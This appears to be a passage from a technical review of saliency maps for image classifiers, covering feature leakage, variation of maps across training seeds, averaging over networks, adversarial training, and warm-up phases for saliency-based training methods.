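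Both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images. Blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the square.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage, in which the map of one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. To check this, they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, and the resulting maps highlighted the digit but not the square. On the original data set, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that covers parts of the image all showed leakage too.

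A simplified version of the task shows how leakage arises. Each image has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. Two scores that classify every image correctly are

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_i - \tfrac12\bigr) - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(-x_i - \tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr]$$

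Suppose the second pixel is 1. The gradient of $f$ is 1 at each of the first five pixels, so its map doesn't show which one contains the evidence. The gradient of $g$ is 1 at the second pixel and 0 everywhere else, because small changes to a pixel with value zero don't raise it to the threshold of ½.

A ReLU network can represent both functions. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution whose gradient, like that of $f$, is equally strong at all five pixels. Theory suggests that training tends towards maximum-margin solutions. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units gave the five pixels equal weight.

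The map of $f$ describes $f$ correctly, because raising any of the five pixels would raise the score, just as drawing part of a digit over the square in BlockMNIST might change the network's answer. The error comes from reading the map as a guide to the evidence in this image. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people normally use saliency maps to find that evidence.

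Nobody knows exactly which pixels are irrelevant in ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues retrained two networks, one on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and the other on the same number of pixels with the smallest gradients. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten groups of ImageNet classes, it was less accurate whenever the images kept less than about 40 per cent of their pixels. Ranking pixels by gradient worked better for a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, but no better than ranking them randomly for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

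This test depends on the retrained networks using the same features as the original one, which they may not. The pattern of blanked pixels could also contain information about the label. BlockMNIST has neither problem, so it provides clearer evidence.

Shah and colleagues also asked whether leftover starting weights could explain the poor maps. On four data sets, they compared the gradients at every pixel before and after training and found no correlation. The gradients were also at least ten times as large after training, so noise that kept its original size would make up no more than about a tenth of the map. They conclude that training, not random initialisation, causes the poor quality. This holds for noise that survives unchanged, but the random start can also affect which solution the network reaches, which can't be detected by comparing one network before and after training.

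### Thirty networks, thirty maps

Woerl and colleagues measured this effect by training 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each network started from different random weights and saw the training images in a different random order. The networks reached similar accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, but their gradient maps for the same image often differed greatly. In one hand-picked example, two networks' maps for a photograph of a golf ball highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

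To quantify the variation, they computed the average map $\mu$ of an image over all the networks, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that a typical network's map deviates from the average map by as much as the average map's own length. Woerl and colleagues call the deviation initialisation noise, although it includes the effect of the random order of the training images.

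The table gives the ratios for Imagenette, averaged over images. SHAP divides the score among the pixels according to a rule from game theory. The SmoothGrad row applies SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.585 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.725 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.724 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.978 |
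| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.418 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.919 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.748 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 3.171 | 1.370 |

For the plain gradient on ResNet-18, the noise is 70 per cent larger than the signal. The ratio also determines roughly how similar two networks' maps are. Their deviations from the average are independent, so only the shared part $\mu$ contributes to their similarity, and the cosine similarity is about

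$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

This gives 0.26 for gradient maps, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's advantage is real but probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Its final ReLU removes all negative scores, so scores from different networks can't cancel when averaged. Even if the networks' maps were unrelated, positive scores with an exponential distribution would give a ratio of 1, because that distribution's mean equals its standard deviation. Unrelated signed maps would give a ratio close to 0, or about 0.18 with 30 networks, because the average of 30 such maps is not exactly zero. SHAP's 0.386 is therefore not far above the value for unrelated maps.

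SHAP's low ratio doesn't make it a bad method. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that precisely identifies the features a network uses may show the differences between networks more clearly. They also found no relationship between an image's ratio and how well the networks classified it, so a confident, correct prediction doesn't mean that the map is reproducible.

### Where the variation comes from

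The networks had trained quickly, with a step size that rose and then fell. To test whether this caused the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained another 30 networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent for 30 epochs. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.79, so the maps still contained more noise than signal. Replacing batch normalisation with a version that normalises each image separately also barely changed the ratio (0.702 instead of 0.694).

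To test the effect of architecture, 20 networks were trained on Fashion-MNIST for each combination of depth, from one to four convolutional layers, and several widths between 4 and 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of width, as expected if the filters' random contributions partly average out. It fell with each added layer, and fell most when non-linear steps, either ReLUs or max-pooling, were added. Networks with a single layer and no such steps had by far the most reproducible maps.

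This pattern fits the theory described earlier, in which deep networks can converge to many solutions but a linear classifier on separable data converges to only one. Woerl and colleagues note that their results would also fit another explanation, in which depth and non-linearity amplify small numerical differences between runs.

In another experiment, every network had the same starting weights, and only the random choices during training varied. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. This increase of 0.136 is not very large, given that the same architecture scored 0.589 in the main experiment, but it suggests that the starting weights account for only part of the variation.

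The two ratios allow a rough estimate of how large that part is. Let the total variance be 1, and let $b$ be the part that comes from the starting weights whatever the order of the images. When all the networks share a start, $b$ no longer counts as noise. It becomes part of their common average instead, so

$$0.830^2 = \frac{0.694^2 + b}{1 - b}$$

which gives $b \approx 0.12$. By this estimate, about an eighth of the variance comes from the starting weights alone, and "initialisation noise" is a misleading name for the rest.

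*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of randomness in training and finds that weight initialisation has the most influence and makes explanations least stable. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true because the effects of these sources aren't additive. If training is sensitive enough, changing either the initial weights or the image order is enough to lead the network to a different solution. Changing only the initial weights then produces large differences between maps, even though a given set of initial weights doesn't favour any particular map once the image order also varies.

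### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many independently trained networks. Averaging $n$ independent maps reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. For gradient maps on ResNet-18, averaging 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.589 to about 3.2.

The noise in an averaged saliency map falls with the square root of the number of networks, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take about 290 networks for gradient maps and about 18 for top-layer Grad-CAM. The average must use signed scores, because the absolute values of noise don't cancel.

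For gradient maps, the average has an exact meaning. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c^{(k)}(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_c^{(k)}(x)\right)$$

where $S_c^{(k)}$ is the logit of network $k$. The average map is thus the gradient map of an ensemble that averages the networks' logits. It is faithful to the ensemble, but not to any one of its members.

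In the first section's example of two identical pixels, one network ended with the weights (1.6, 0.4) and another with (0.4, 1.6). The average of their maps is (1, 1), which correctly shows that both pixels predict the label equally well, so it is better than either single map for learning about the data. But it would mislead a hospital that uses the first network and wants to know what happens if the second pixel fails, because that network gives the pixel a weight of 0.4, not 1.

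Averaging also does not remove errors that the networks share. If all 30 networks trained on BlockMNIST highlight the empty block, their average will highlight it too, with less noise. Woerl and colleagues warn that the average still depends on the architecture and training settings, and that averaging does not overcome the limits of gradients as explanations.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) combines saliency maps across images instead of across networks. It divides each Grad-CAM map into blocks, for example a 16-by-16 grid, ranks the blocks by their average score, and takes the median rank of each block over the whole test set. It then correlates these rankings between classifiers to test whether a classifier of, say, hair colour uses the same regions as a classifier of gender. The correlations were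 stable when the networks were retrained with different seeds. This method takes much less computation than training dozens of networks to produce one average map, but it gives no information about individual images, and it works best when the photographs are aligned, as portraits are.

### Can all the maps be right?

If two networks rely on different features, faithful maps of them must differ, so a difference between maps doesn't prove that either is wrong. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that a correct explanation of an unstable model must also be unstable. Plain gradient maps can certainly differ without any being wrong, because each is the exact derivative of its own network's score.

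Many different models can perform equally well on the same task, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes the usual formal definition, in which a Rashomon set contains all the models whose loss is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best model's loss. Breiman had already shown that the models in such a set can rank the input features differently.

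Whether the variation is a problem depends on what the map is used for. Someone checking a particular network for a hidden shortcut needs only that network's map. The variation is a problem for someone using a network to discover which features of a tissue sample predict a patient's outcome, because the answer depends on a random seed. Woerl and colleagues are mainly concerned with this second use. They agree that the variation does not prove the maps wrong, but conclude that the maps must at least sometimes be incomplete.

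A difference between two networks' saliency maps is weaker evidence that the networks differ when the method only approximates a network's behaviour. LIME relies on random alterations of the image, so two LIME maps can differ even for the same network. One could test whether a difference is real by removing the top pixels of each map from the image in turn and recording both networks' scores. If each network's score falls most when it loses the pixels from its own map, the networks rely on different pixels.

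### Newer measurements, including transformers

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) tested vision transformers, which Woerl and colleagues did not, and sorted the trained models into three groups by whether their patch-based explanations were aligned, inverted or absent. The training data made some outcomes more likely but didn't determine them. In one configuration, three training runs that differed only in their random seed ended in three different groups. Two transformer classifiers, each trained with three seeds, also showed very different patterns. Three seeds are too few to estimate how common each outcome is, but enough to show that one trained transformer can't represent the others.

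Saliency maps can be less reliable when the data set is very small. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select biological measurements related to heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed, the stability index of the selected sets was between 0.00 and 0.06, where 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical sets. A t-test, which uses no network, chose the same measurements every time. Thirteen samples don't cover most directions in the input space, so the starting weights can dominate the ranking.

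By contrast, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found highly reproducible maps. They trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. For each of six architectures, they froze the pretrained convolutional layers and trained only a small network on top, repeating the training ten times with different random starts and data splits.

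| Architecture | Correlation of Grad-CAM maps between runs | Overlap of top 5 per cent of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The frozen layers explain much of this agreement. The feature maps that Grad-CAM combines were identical in all ten runs, so only the weights it gave them could vary. Any peculiarity of the shared pretrained network is present in every saliency map. Retraining the convolutional layers from scratch could produce much lower agreement. Agreement between architectures was generally weak. The average correlation between most pairs of architectures was close to zero for a method that masks parts of the image and records the change in the prediction.

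The two VGG networks also show that a reproducible map can reflect the wrong property. Their maps agreed almost perfectly from run to run, but they showed what makes an image look good rather than what makes it look authentic. People tend to rate sharp, well-made images as more authentic, so a network can predict authenticity ratings fairly well by judging image quality. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson had statistically removed the influence of quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03).

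### Training networks to have cleaner maps

Adversarial training changes the network instead of correcting the map. It alters each training image, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered image.

The ten-pixel example shows why adversarial training can prevent leakage. Suppose an adversary can change every pixel by up to 0.35. For an image with the label +1, lowering each of the first five pixels by 0.35 reduces $f$ from 1 to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, so $f$ misclassifies the image. For $g$, the four empty pixels stay below the threshold and add nothing, while the informative pixel falls to 0.65 and still contributes 0.15. Training against this adversary therefore favours $g$, whose map marks only the informative pixel. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on this task with the same limit, the networks' maps highlighted only that pixel.

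On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and ignored the square, with no loss of accuracy. In the retraining test on photographs, adversarial training also led large gradients to mark the more informative pixels. For three common architectures, networks retrained on the 20 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients were about 15 percentage points more accurate than those retrained on the 20 per cent with the smallest. After ordinary training, the difference was between −5 and 2 points.

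*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps near the start of the network, mixes them with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. The idea is that abrupt changes in the feature maps cause abrupt changes in the gradient.

The table shows the results for plain gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity and is higher when a few pixels have most of the total score. Output-side instability measures how much the map changes relative to the logits when an image is altered slightly but the prediction stays the same. Lower instability is better.

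| Data set and training | Accuracy, per cent | Gini index | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
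| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| Imagenette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three data sets. It also made them more stable to noise in the image, and smoothing improved this further. But it increased output-side instability, which is the change in the map relative to the change in the logits. The maps could therefore change noticeably while the logits hardly changed. Part of this increase may come from the measure itself, since adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive to small changes in the image, which makes the denominator smaller. Smoothing reversed most of the increase on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

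The loss of accuracy is a more serious drawback. On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, and smoothing lowered it by another 4.2. The cleaner maps describe a network that is wrong about a third of the time, and they can't explain the decisions of the accurate network it replaced.

Stability isn't evidence of correctness either. For a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* proves that

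$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

so the map is stable if the function $H$ has little curvature. A linear model has none, which makes its map perfectly stable even if its weights are random.

In a test that removes high-scoring pixels and measures the effect on the network, adversarial training improved the gradient maps slightly on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other two data sets. Human ratings of the maps improved much more. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. These ratings reflect how sensible the maps looked, since the students could not judge whether a map matched what the network had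 used.

These experiments measure how a map changes when the image changes, not when the network is trained again. Adversarial training rules out some solutions, such as $f$ in the ten-pixel task, so the remaining networks might be more alike. Repeating the experiment of Woerl and colleagues with 30 adversarially trained networks would test this.

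## Warm-up phases in methods that use saliency during training

Some training methods use saliency maps to choose which pixels to keep, mask, penalise or mix with another image. If the maps come from the network still in training, the maps and the training depend on each other. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) notes that better maps can improve the classifier, which then produces better maps, but that maps from the first epochs may mean very little because the weights start out random. A saliency warm-up keeps those first maps out of the training.

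### How an early error reinforces itself

Suppose each image has two pixels and a label of +1 or −1. Pixel 1 always equals the label. Pixel 2 equals the label in three quarters of the images and has the opposite sign in the rest. A linear model starts with random weights (0.1, 0.3) and trains with the logistic loss and a step size of 1. At every step, a saliency method keeps the pixel with the larger gradient, sets the other to zero, and trains the model on the altered image.

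1. The first map ranks pixel 2 higher, so the method sets pixel 1 to zero.
2. A pixel with value zero gives its weight no update. The weight of pixel 1 therefore stays at 0.1, while that of pixel 2 rises to 0.48.
3. The next map ranks pixel 2 higher by a wider margin, so the method sets pixel 1 to zero again.

The weight of pixel 2 approaches 1.10 and the model stays at 75 per cent accuracy, although pixel 1 alone would give 100 per cent. The table compares this result with two remedies, either taking a single ordinary step before the method starts or averaging each update over the altered image and the whole image.

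| Step | Altered images only | One ordinary step first | Altered and whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.10, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.30) |
| 1 | (0.10, 0.48) | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.32, 0.47) |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.61) | (0.91, 0.46) | (0.50, 0.59) |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.71) | (1.19, 0.46) | (0.66, 0.67) |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.79) | (1.43, 0.46) | (0.80, 0.73) |

Both remedies work here. With whole images in every update, the model corrects the ranking by itself at step 4, without any warm-up.

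The error persists in the first column because a linear model has the same saliency map for every image. In a deep network with shattered gradients, the noise differs from image to image, so the method's mistakes should partly average out. Patterns that appear in the same places in every image, such as the grid from a filter with a stride of 2, are more likely to start a loop.

### Ordinary epochs first

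*Saliency Grafting* (Park, Yang et al., 2021) gives the clearest example of a saliency warm-up. The method pastes parts of one training image onto another. To find the important parts, it sums the absolute values of all the filter outputs at each position of the last convolutional layer, rescales the sums with a softmax, and keeps the positions above the average. It then drops some of these at random and pastes the rest. The new image's label mixes the two original labels, weighted by how much of each image's saliency is still visible.

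The network first trains for five epochs without this augmentation because early maps "can be noisy". Training runs lasted 100 to 600 epochs, so the warm-up took up 0.8 to 5 per cent of training. Park and colleagues tested different thresholds, selection rules and label mixtures, but not different warm-up lengths.

Park and colleagues' five-epoch warm-up is a poor guide for gradient maps, because their maps consist of activations. Cao and Wu found that summed filter outputs locate objects fairly well even in an untrained ResNet-50, so this kind of map may need little or no warm-up. Park and colleagues also tried class activation maps, which weight each filter by its importance to the class. With these maps, the error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 15.32 to 15.70 per cent. They argue that class-specific maps can miss the object when the network predicts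 the wrong class. Wrong predictions are most common early in training, but the experiment doesn't show at what stage the maps increased the error.

The random selection also guards against the loop. Park and colleagues argue that if the method always pasted the highest-scoring region, the network would repeatedly see the parts it already recognises and learn little about the rest of the object. Replacing a fixed choice of top regions with a random one lowered the error from 16.34 to 15.67 per cent. This supports their argument, although random selection also makes the training images more varied, which could lower the error for other reasons.

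### Maps from a finished network

Apicella and colleagues extend the warm-up to a complete first round of training. They train a classifier, compute a SHAP map of every training image for its correct class, and freeze the classifier's feature extractor. In the second stage, they train a new branch to reproduce the maps and a new final classifier that uses both the frozen features and the branch's internal representation. The loss is the classification loss plus a multiple of the squared error between the stored and reproduced maps. Because the stored maps never change, errors in them can't grow or disappear, and the second stage trains the new branch to copy them.

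*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to gradient maps. The method computes the maps with a trained network and picks the smallest set of pixels that accounts for more than half of the total gradient. Adversarial training then perturbs only the other pixels.

Using saliency maps from a fully trained network avoids the random maps of early training, but not the errors that remain after convergence. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient map of a trained network was no better than chance at picking out informative pixels. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) reports a similar problem with Grad-CAM, whose diffuse maps may include the background. Using these maps to choose which parts of an image to alter can misdirect training.

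### A separate saliency detector

*SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) avoids the circular problem by using a detector that marks what stands out visually in an image and doesn't depend on the network. The method cuts out a patch around the brightest point of the detector's map, pastes it onto another image, and mixes the labels in proportion to area. It needs no warm-up because an image's map stays the same throughout training.

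Uddin and colleagues compared four saliency detectors and chose one from 2010 that uses no deep learning, because it gave the best results on both of their data sets. CutMix pastes a randomly chosen rectangle, so comparing it with SaliencyMix shows what the detector adds. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error was 9.44 per cent for CutMix and 7.59 per cent for SaliencyMix. When training also used the usual random crops and flips, the gap narrowed to 3.78 against 3.65 per cent. In *SAGE*, Ma, Dvornik and colleagues (2022) found SaliencyMix slightly less accurate than CutMix on CIFAR-10 with a similar network (96.15 against 96.27 per cent).

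Such detectors are still in use. In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) find salient patches with the spectral residual method, which looks for unusual parts of an image's frequency spectrum. They then rotate and blur the patches and blend them back into the same image. This detector never uses the model, although they describe its maps as highlighting regions critical to the model's predictions. If a photograph labelled "bird" shows a bright car behind a small bird, the detector may well choose the car.

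Even masks from more advanced detectors can be imprecise and make the classifier worse, as *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found in a preliminary experiment with ready-made segmentation models, which divide an image into objects. The paper instead trains a mask generator together with the classifier, which brings back the circular dependence.

### Phasing in a penalty, or restricting it

A saliency penalty doesn't have to start at full strength. If training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda(t)$ times a penalty on the map, the weight could rise gradually:

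$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{t - t_0}{r}\right) \quad\text{for } t \ge t_0$$

The weight is zero until epoch $t_0$ and reaches its maximum $r$ epochs later. None of the methods in this section uses such a schedule, so its benefit is a guess.

Gradually increasing the weight of a saliency penalty may not make its effect gradual. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports results for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed-weight penalty on saliency outside the item of clothing. Even small weights changed the maps, and larger ones added little. If a hundredth of the maximum weight were enough, a linear increase over 20 epochs would reach it in a fifth of an epoch, and the penalty would take effect almost at once. However, these networks had the small weight throughout training, and applying it only briefly might have less effect.

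Another approach is to apply the penalty only to some images. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) applies its attribution penalty at regular intervals, and only to images that the network classifies correctly. But an untrained network may classify every image as "dog" because of initial guessing bias, so every dog image counts as correct and receives the penalty. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) also requires high confidence and a compact highlighted area, and it starts from a pretrained network. The paper calls pretraining necessary because the maps are meaningful only if the predictions are. Both methods find important regions by searching over parts of the image rather than by computing gradients.

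### No delay at all

A stated warm-up for pixel gradients is hard to find, even among methods from 2025 and 2026. Several methods use gradient maps from the first step. The best known is saliency guided training, which Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, introduced to make gradient maps less noisy. Each step has four parts:

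1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input.
2. Replace the lowest-scoring features with random values. For images, this is half of all the features.
3. Run the network on both the original and the masked image.
4. Update the weights to lower the classification loss on the original image plus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here $\lambda$ is 1.

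The algorithm as printed sorts signed gradients, so it would first mask features with strongly negative gradients, which Ismail and colleagues count as informative. Sorting by absolute value would fit their description better.

The algorithm starts in the first epoch, as does the version in *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025). On an untrained network, the masked half is nearly random, so the first updates train the network to tolerate random noise in half of the image. This is unlikely to do lasting harm, especially since the classification loss always uses the whole image.

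An experiment by Ismail and colleagues comes close to testing a delay. They trained networks on MNIST in three ways, removed the pixels with the highest gradients, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining accuracy. A smaller area means that the map gives high gradients to pixels the network depends on.

| Training | Area |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3360.4 |
| Saliency guided from the start | 1817.6 |
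| Ordinary, then saliency guided | 2258.8 |

The late start achieved 71 per cent of the improvement. This is evidence against a long delay, but it isn't strong, because the networks may also have had different numbers of guided epochs. On CIFAR-10, the guided stage took 70 epochs after ordinary training, compared with 124 from scratch. If each guided epoch takes 75 seconds and each ordinary one 24, then 118 ordinary epochs followed by 70 guided ones take about 135 minutes, compared with 155 for guided training from scratch. The late start is therefore attractive mainly to someone who already has a trained network.

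A warm-up would not make these maps reproducible either. In the earlier example of two identical pixels, ordinary training ends at (1.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 1.6), depending on the random start. Guided training that starts from either result masks the weaker pixel and pushes the weights towards (2, 0) or (0, 2), respectively. Each map becomes cleaner, but the two maps no longer overlap.

Al-afandi, Magyar and Horváth (2022), in *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation*, penalise differences between the gradient maps of an image and a transformed copy, after reversing the transformation on the copy's map. They note that saliency maps are useful only once the network has learned distinguishing features, yet they apply the penalty from the first iteration. The penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points across five architectures. In smaller tests with a ResNet-18, it helped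 in 13 of 18 comparisons and hurt in four. They did not test a later start, so it is unclear whether applying the penalty early increased or reduced the gain.

SAGE, by Ma and colleagues, blends two images pixel by pixel, weighting each image in proportion to the size of its gradient at that pixel. The gradients come from the partly trained network, and neither the algorithm nor the 300-epoch schedule includes a warm-up. While the maps are still noise, the weights fluctuate around the same value across the whole image, so the result resembles Mixup, which blends two whole images in a single proportion. Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.07 to 95.97 per cent, and SAGE raised it to 96.95. Uninformative maps at the start of training therefore probably make SAGE less effective but still useful.

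### What a warm-up assumes

Ending a warm-up when the loss is low assumes that a low loss means the saliency map is informative about the task. The clearest counterexample is a network that has memorised shuffled labels, which has a low loss but an uninformative map. High accuracy on new images rules out such memorisation, but networks trained on BlockMNIST were almost perfect on new images and their maps still highlighted the empty block. A method that keeps the highest-scoring pixels would have kept part of that block.

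The saliency map may also keep changing after the loss has settled, as in the three-pixel model. The elliptic-curve maps of Howard and colleagues kept concentrating at small primes after becoming smooth, so a smooth map may still be changing.

If the network learns a shortcut during the warm-up, the saliency stage can strengthen it. Suppose every photograph of a horse has a watermark, and the map highlights the watermark. A mixing method then pastes the watermark onto other images and adds "horse" to their labels, while a masking method removes parts of the horse. A longer warm-up can make this worse, because some shortcuts, like the star in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, become prominent only late in training.

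Finally, a method that acts on the map assumes that further training wouldn't have changed it much. This assumption fails in the earlier glare example, where the map ignores pixel 2 after one step, although the best solution subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. If a method permanently masks pixel 2 at this point, the model can't learn the subtraction. It then has to guess on the half of the images in which pixel 1 is zero, so its accuracy stays at 75 per cent. The map was faithful when the method used it, but the warm-up was too short.

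### The cost of waiting

These risks are a reason for a long warm-up, but some training aids work best early. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay and data augmentation on or off at different points in training. Their main runs lasted 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 instead of epoch 0 raised the test error of a ResNet-18 from 5 to 7 per cent. Stopping it after about 100 epochs caused practically no increase in error.

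They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, at different points in the run. It improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when applied in epochs 0 to 50, by 1.39 in epochs 25 to 75, and by only 0.24 in epochs 50 to 100. A 50-epoch window of data augmentation (random crops and flips) had about the same effect wherever it was placed. Without batch normalisation, however, augmentation mattered most in the middle of training.

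Whether this carries over to saliency depends on what the method does. Mixing methods are a form of data augmentation, so a delay of five epochs in 300 should do little harm. A gradient penalty is more like weight decay, in that it restricts which functions the network can easily learn. Delaying it may therefore do more harm, which would fit the weaker result Ismail and colleagues got with a late start. But weight decay also shrinks the weights, which makes each step relatively larger in a network with batch normalisation. A saliency penalty need not have this effect, so the figure of 50 epochs doesn't transfer to it.

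During a saliency warm-up, other regularization such as weight decay, crops and flips can run from the first step, and a mixing method can paste random patches until its saliency maps are usable. Waiting also saves time. Al-afandi and colleagues found that the saliency penalty made each training step take seven to nine times as long.

### Choosing and checking a warm-up length

No published experiment seems to vary only the length of a saliency warm-up, so there is no standard length to copy. A researcher can choose one using two pilot runs that differ in random initialization and image order. Both runs use ordinary training with the usual weight decay and augmentation, and save a checkpoint at step 0 and then every ten epochs. At each checkpoint, the researcher computes signed saliency maps for the correct class on the same 500 held-out images and makes four checks with thresholds fixed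 in advance.

1. **Held-out accuracy** should be close to its final value. This check misses shortcuts that are also present in the held-out images, and it says nothing about how the map ranks the pixels.
2. **Attribution drift**, one minus the rank correlation with the map from ten epochs earlier, should be low. A stable map can still be wrong, and leftover random weights that never change produce no drift at all. Small training steps also lower the drift.
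3. **Similarity to the untrained network's map** should be no higher than the similarity between two unrelated untrained networks. As the randomisation tests showed, a map can differ completely from a random one and still rank an empty pixel first.
4. **Agreement with the second run** should have stopped rising. This check misses errors that both runs share, and low agreement doesn't prove that either map is wrong.

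The effect of small steps on drift matters most during a learning-rate warm-up. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) explains that training benefits from small steps at first because the loss surface can curve more sharply when the loss is high. The paper bounds the curvature by $H_0 + H_1(f - f^*)$, where $f - f^*$ is the distance of the loss from its minimum. With $H_0 = 1$ and $H_1 = 4$, the bound falls from 9 to 1 as that distance falls from 2 to 0, so the safe step size grows ninefold. This analysis does not cover the input gradients. Low drift during the learning-rate warm-up may only mean that the weights have hardly moved, so the drift check should begin after the warm-up ends.

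The choice of similarity measure matters for the third check. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and histograms of gradients, and deliberately leaves out SSIM. Even so, the histograms of two methods that divide the image into regions beforehand had a correlation of about 0.86 after full randomisation, because the region borders come from the image.

For the fourth check, the useful sign is that agreement has levelled off. A fixed target such as 0.8 would be unrealistic, because the results of Woerl and colleagues imply a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 between the gradient maps of two fully trained ResNet-18s.

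In an invented example of how the checks combine, accuracy must be within two percentage points of its final 88 per cent, drift at most 0.35, the correlation with step 0 at most 0.05, and agreement within 0.02 of its final 0.26.

| Epoch | Accuracy, per cent | Drift over ten epochs | Correlation with step 0 | Agreement with second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 86 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
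| 30 | 87 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 88 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

All four conditions hold only from epoch 30. A researcher who judged by accuracy alone would end the warm-up at epoch 20, while the map is still changing. The saliency stage also changes the network, so the researcher should repeat the checks at later checkpoints.

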